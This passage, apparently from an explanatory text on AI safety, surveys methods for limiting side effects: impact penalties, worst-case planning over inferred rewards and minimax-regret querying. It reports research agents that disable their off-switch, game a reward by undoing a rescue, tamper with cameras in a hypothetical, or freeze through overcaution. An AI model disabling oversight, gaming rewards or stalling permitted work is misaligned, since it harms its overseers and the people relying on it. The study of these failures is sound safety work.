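$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Suppose there are five extra goals, each worth 10 if the robot waits. Breaking the vase changes each of them by 3, and walking around it changes each by 0.1. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the penalty is 0.20 for breaking the vase and 0.007 for walking around it, so a shortcut through the vase has to save a lot of time to be worthwhile.

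Turner and colleagues tested this in five grid worlds, where a robot had to reach a goal without, for example, wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person or disabling its own off-switch. A version that planned nine steps ahead, using randomly generated extra goals, got the best outcome in all five, while an ordinary learner failed three. In the crate test, a simpler version needed only five random goals. It would have needed an enormous number if the penalty worked only when one of them happened to resemble "don't cause side effects".

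The robot's behaviour depended heavily on how the researchers defined the penalty. When they penalised only losses of ability, the robot disabled its off-switch, since staying on isn't a loss. When they compared the world with how it would have been if the robot had never acted, it rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward, and put the vase back to be destroyed. When they compared the world with its starting state, the robot blocked a pallet that was on its way to a person.

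Five random goals are unlikely to be enough in a real house. Turner and colleagues speculate that a robot with a limited view of its surroundings would need extra goals related to its task, such as handling vases or cleaning. Choosing those goals still requires a relevance prior. *Be Considerate* (2021) describes a later test in SafeLife, a more complicated simulated world, where a single extra goal worked well, but a neural network had derived that goal from the environment.

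The penalty also measures the robot's abilities, which aren't what people care about. In the grid world, a person who gets bumped disappears, which changes what the robot can do next. But a scalded infant is still in the room, and the robot can do its tasks almost as well as before, so the penalty would be small. One alternative in *Be Considerate* rewards the robot for a person's *empowerment*, roughly how much control that person has over what happens next. This is closer to what people care about, although a scald can be terrible without reducing anybody's control for long.

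Choosing $\lambda$ is another problem. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, point out that the original method has no principled way to do it, and they adjust the penalty's strength during use according to the harm observed so far. Because this adjustment depends on observed harm, the first useful observation about a crucial feature that rarely comes up may be an injury.

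### Planning for the worst plausible weights

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the reward a designer has written as evidence about what she wants, taking into account where she expected the robot to work. In their example, she writes a reward for crossing dirt and grass to reach a target, and never considers that there might be lava.

Let $\tilde w$ be the weights she wrote, and $\tilde\phi$ the average features of the behaviour they produce in the world she had in mind. If she is reasonably good at writing rewards, that behaviour should score well under the true weights $w$:

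$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

$Z(w)$ corrects for how well other rewards she might have written would have scored. Her world contains no lava, so she had no reason to give lava a weight other than zero, and the robot's belief about its true weight stays at the prior (if the prior treats the weights as independent). The same is true of any feature that never varies.

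Since averaging would throw this uncertainty away, the robot draws a set $W$ of possible weights from the posterior and picks the path with the best worst case:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\ \min_{w \in W}\ w^\top\phi(\xi)$$

The researchers tested this on maps that were 5% lava. The robot that took the designer's reward at face value often crossed the lava, while the cautious robot reliably avoided it when it had a feature for each type of terrain. The cautious robot also did well with 50 raw sensor readings and no feature for lava. This is an advantage over methods that need a list of named features, because something nobody has named can still produce unusual readings. Both robots did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because lava had to get one of those labels and was sometimes labelled "target".

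The rule also helps with features that vary together. If the robot can't tell whether a weight of −4 belongs to the laptop or the apple, the worst case for a path close to either is −4 times the closeness, so the robot keeps away from both. In a test of this kind, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to another. The cautious robot went to the real target, which looked like the target to both sensors.

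A sparse prior can undermine this protection. In the example of the box in the hall, only one draw in 200 has the weight of −10. A set of 100 draws has a 61% chance of containing none with that weight, and the robot would then move the box. With 1,000 draws, the chance falls to 0.7%. The lava test didn't have this problem because its prior didn't concentrate on zero. A designer who combines a sparse prior with worst-case planning should therefore add the harmful possibilities by hand rather than rely on random draws to include them.

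The rule also needs a reference point. If the designer measures every feature relative to one particular action, that action always scores zero, and the robot will choose it unless some alternative beats it under every set of weights in $W$. If the reference action is staying still, an uncertain robot stops. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got better results by using the average behaviour in the designer's original world as the reference, so that an uncertain robot tries to behave as usual. They suspect this worked because the test maps resembled the original ones. Stopping is the better default for a robot with hot coffee and an infant in front of it.

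Worst-case planning leads a robot to avoid unfamiliar things whether they are good or bad. A robot that avoids unfamiliar lava also avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. They expect the eventual solution to involve asking the designer.

### Asking before changing something

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, work out which questions a robot should ask its user. The robot sorts features into those it may change, those it must not change and those it is unsure about, and it leaves the last group unchanged until the user gives permission.

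In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. The other routes go through a closed door, and the faster ones also involve moving one of two boxes. The robot first plans as if it could change anything, and finds that it would dirty the carpet. It then plans again without dirtying the carpet, and finds that it would open the door and move a box. It repeats this, ruling out more changes, until its plans affect no new features. A third box and another door never appear in any of these plans, so the robot has no reason to ask about them, even if the user cares about them a great deal.

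If the robot can ask about only a few of the remaining features, it picks the question with the smallest *maximum regret*. For a question $q$, this is

$$\max_{q',\,C}\ \bigl[u(q', C) - u(q, C)\bigr]$$

where $C$ is the set of features the user is happy to see changed, $q'$ is another question the robot could have asked, and $u$ is the value of the best permitted plan after the answer. Suppose a route that changes nothing takes ten minutes, crossing the carpet takes two and moving a box takes five. If the robot asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is off limits but the box would have been fine, which wastes five minutes. If it asks about the box, the worst case is that the carpet would have been fine, which wastes eight. So it asks about the carpet.

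Adding a relevance prior can reverse this choice. If there is a 90% chance that the user minds a dirty carpet and a 20% chance that she minds the box moving, asking about the carpet saves 0.8 minutes on average and asking about the box saves 4 minutes. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version with probabilities, but used the same probability for every feature.

In tests on 1,500 random grids with ten carpets each, the method always found the question with the smallest maximum regret, and it was faster than checking every combination. Its lead over a simpler method was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten useful features. The method assumes that the user always answers correctly, but real people may find some questions hard to answer, or may give permission without thinking of the one situation where the change is dangerous.

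In an extension, the user may allow a door to be open as long as it ends up closed. The robot then prefers to ask about the carpet, because closing the door takes only one extra step. The same principle makes sense for the coffee robot. It should be careful without asking when that takes little effort, and ask when being careful would take a lot. By contrast, robots that ask about underspecified features choose questions based on what the answers would reveal about the reward.

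Language-model agents, by contrast, tend to ask too few questions and to ask about the wrong things. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, agents received no replies to their questions. The researchers estimated how much replies would have helped by replacing the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with the same system's average result on complete instructions. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but by only 3.2 percentage points when constraints were missing. These gains suggest that agents asked questions in roughly 30% of the runs without a goal but only about 4% of the runs without constraints.

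The likely reason is that an agent missing a goal has to ask or guess what to produce, while one missing a constraint, such as which files are off limits, can finish without noticing a problem. Zhang and colleagues' method avoids this because the robot checks what its plan would change before it acts. Similarly, Huang and colleagues recommend that the software around a model, called a harness, let the agent ask about an unsettled requirement before any tool call that depends on it. The choice of harness already makes a large difference to how often agents ask. Averaged over all the incomplete instructions, they asked in 26.6% of runs with one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three, a wider spread than between models.

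### Keeping changes within what people can follow

According to the comprehension principle, people by default care only about things they could in principle understand or influence. This suggests another limit on side effects. A robot would be free to cause changes explained by easily understood variables, but would treat changes explained only by harder-to-understand variables as undesirable unless someone approves them.

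Suppose a robot is rewarded when cameras see it pile up stones. It could carry the stones, which means moving a few large objects slowly along smooth paths, or fake the video by altering the cameras' electronics in ways that are much harder to follow. The limit would rule out faking the video even if nobody had thought to list camera tampering as a feature.

This is only a sketch, since nobody has defined ease of comprehension precisely enough to test it. It would also need exceptions for work that is inherently hard to follow, such as designing a drug. It would not protect the laptop or the infant, because spilled coffee is very easy to comprehend. It could add protection against strange and highly technical side effects, but the robot would still need a relevance prior for ordinary ones.

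### When protecting everything stops the robot

A robot that treats every unknown feature as off limits can work only if there are few such features. Any trip with the mug wears the carpet, makes a noise, stirs up dust and drains the battery. If all of these are off limits, the robot can't make the trip, and it can't stand still either, because that also drains the battery. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no safe plan, and they kept two edges of their grids free of carpets to guarantee one. In their follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), the robot asks questions until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists, using as few as it can on average.

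Penalties lead to the same paralysis. In the grid worlds of Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the robot could earn nothing from any extra goal. Finishing therefore carried a penalty of $\lambda$, leaving a net reward of $1 - \lambda$. With $\lambda$ above one, the robot never went to the goal. Worst-case planning can have a similar effect because the possible losses add up. If a trip changes 50 doubtful features and each change could lose the robot 0.1 points, the robot will make the trip only if it is worth more than 5 points, even if hardly any of those features matter.

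Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a large $\lambda$ and lowering it until the robot does something useful. This is safer than starting low, but lowering $\lambda$ weakens the protection of infants and of dust at the same rate.

A relevance prior lets the robot relax about the dust first. Suppose a trip would change 1,000 features, guarding each one costs a cent, and failing to guard one that matters costs $10. The prior gives 20 of them a 20% chance of mattering and the other 980 a chance of one in 10,000. These are the expected costs per trip:

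| What the robot guards | Cost of guarding | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $40.98 | $40.98 |
| All 1,000 features | $10.00 | $0 | $10.00 |
| The 20 likely features | $0.20 | $0.98 | $1.18 |

If the prior spread the same total probability evenly, every feature would have a 0.4% chance of mattering and an expected harm of four cents, so the robot would have to guard all 1,000. The expected number of features that matter is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how well the prior separates the features. The uneven prior also shortens the list of questions from 1,000 to 20.

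There is still a 9% chance that at least one of the 980 unguarded features matters. That risk is tolerable if each feature could cause only a $10 loss, but it wouldn't be if one of them were distance to an infant. Under the protection rule, a feature is worth guarding if the probability that it matters exceeds the cost of protection divided by the possible loss, so a one-in-10,000 chance of a $1 million injury justifies spending up to $100. The robot needs a rough estimate of each feature's possible harm as well as the probability that it matters. A language model could supply both, but the robot won't guard or ask about a feature that the model rates as both irrelevant and harmless.

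People can also reduce the number of features whose relevance a robot has to settle. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) gives the example of a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it, and proposes shaping the environment as well as learning from the user's feedback. If the owner rolls up the rug or puts a gate across the nursery door, she removes a feature from the robot's decision, and the robot no longer needs to know how much she cares about it.
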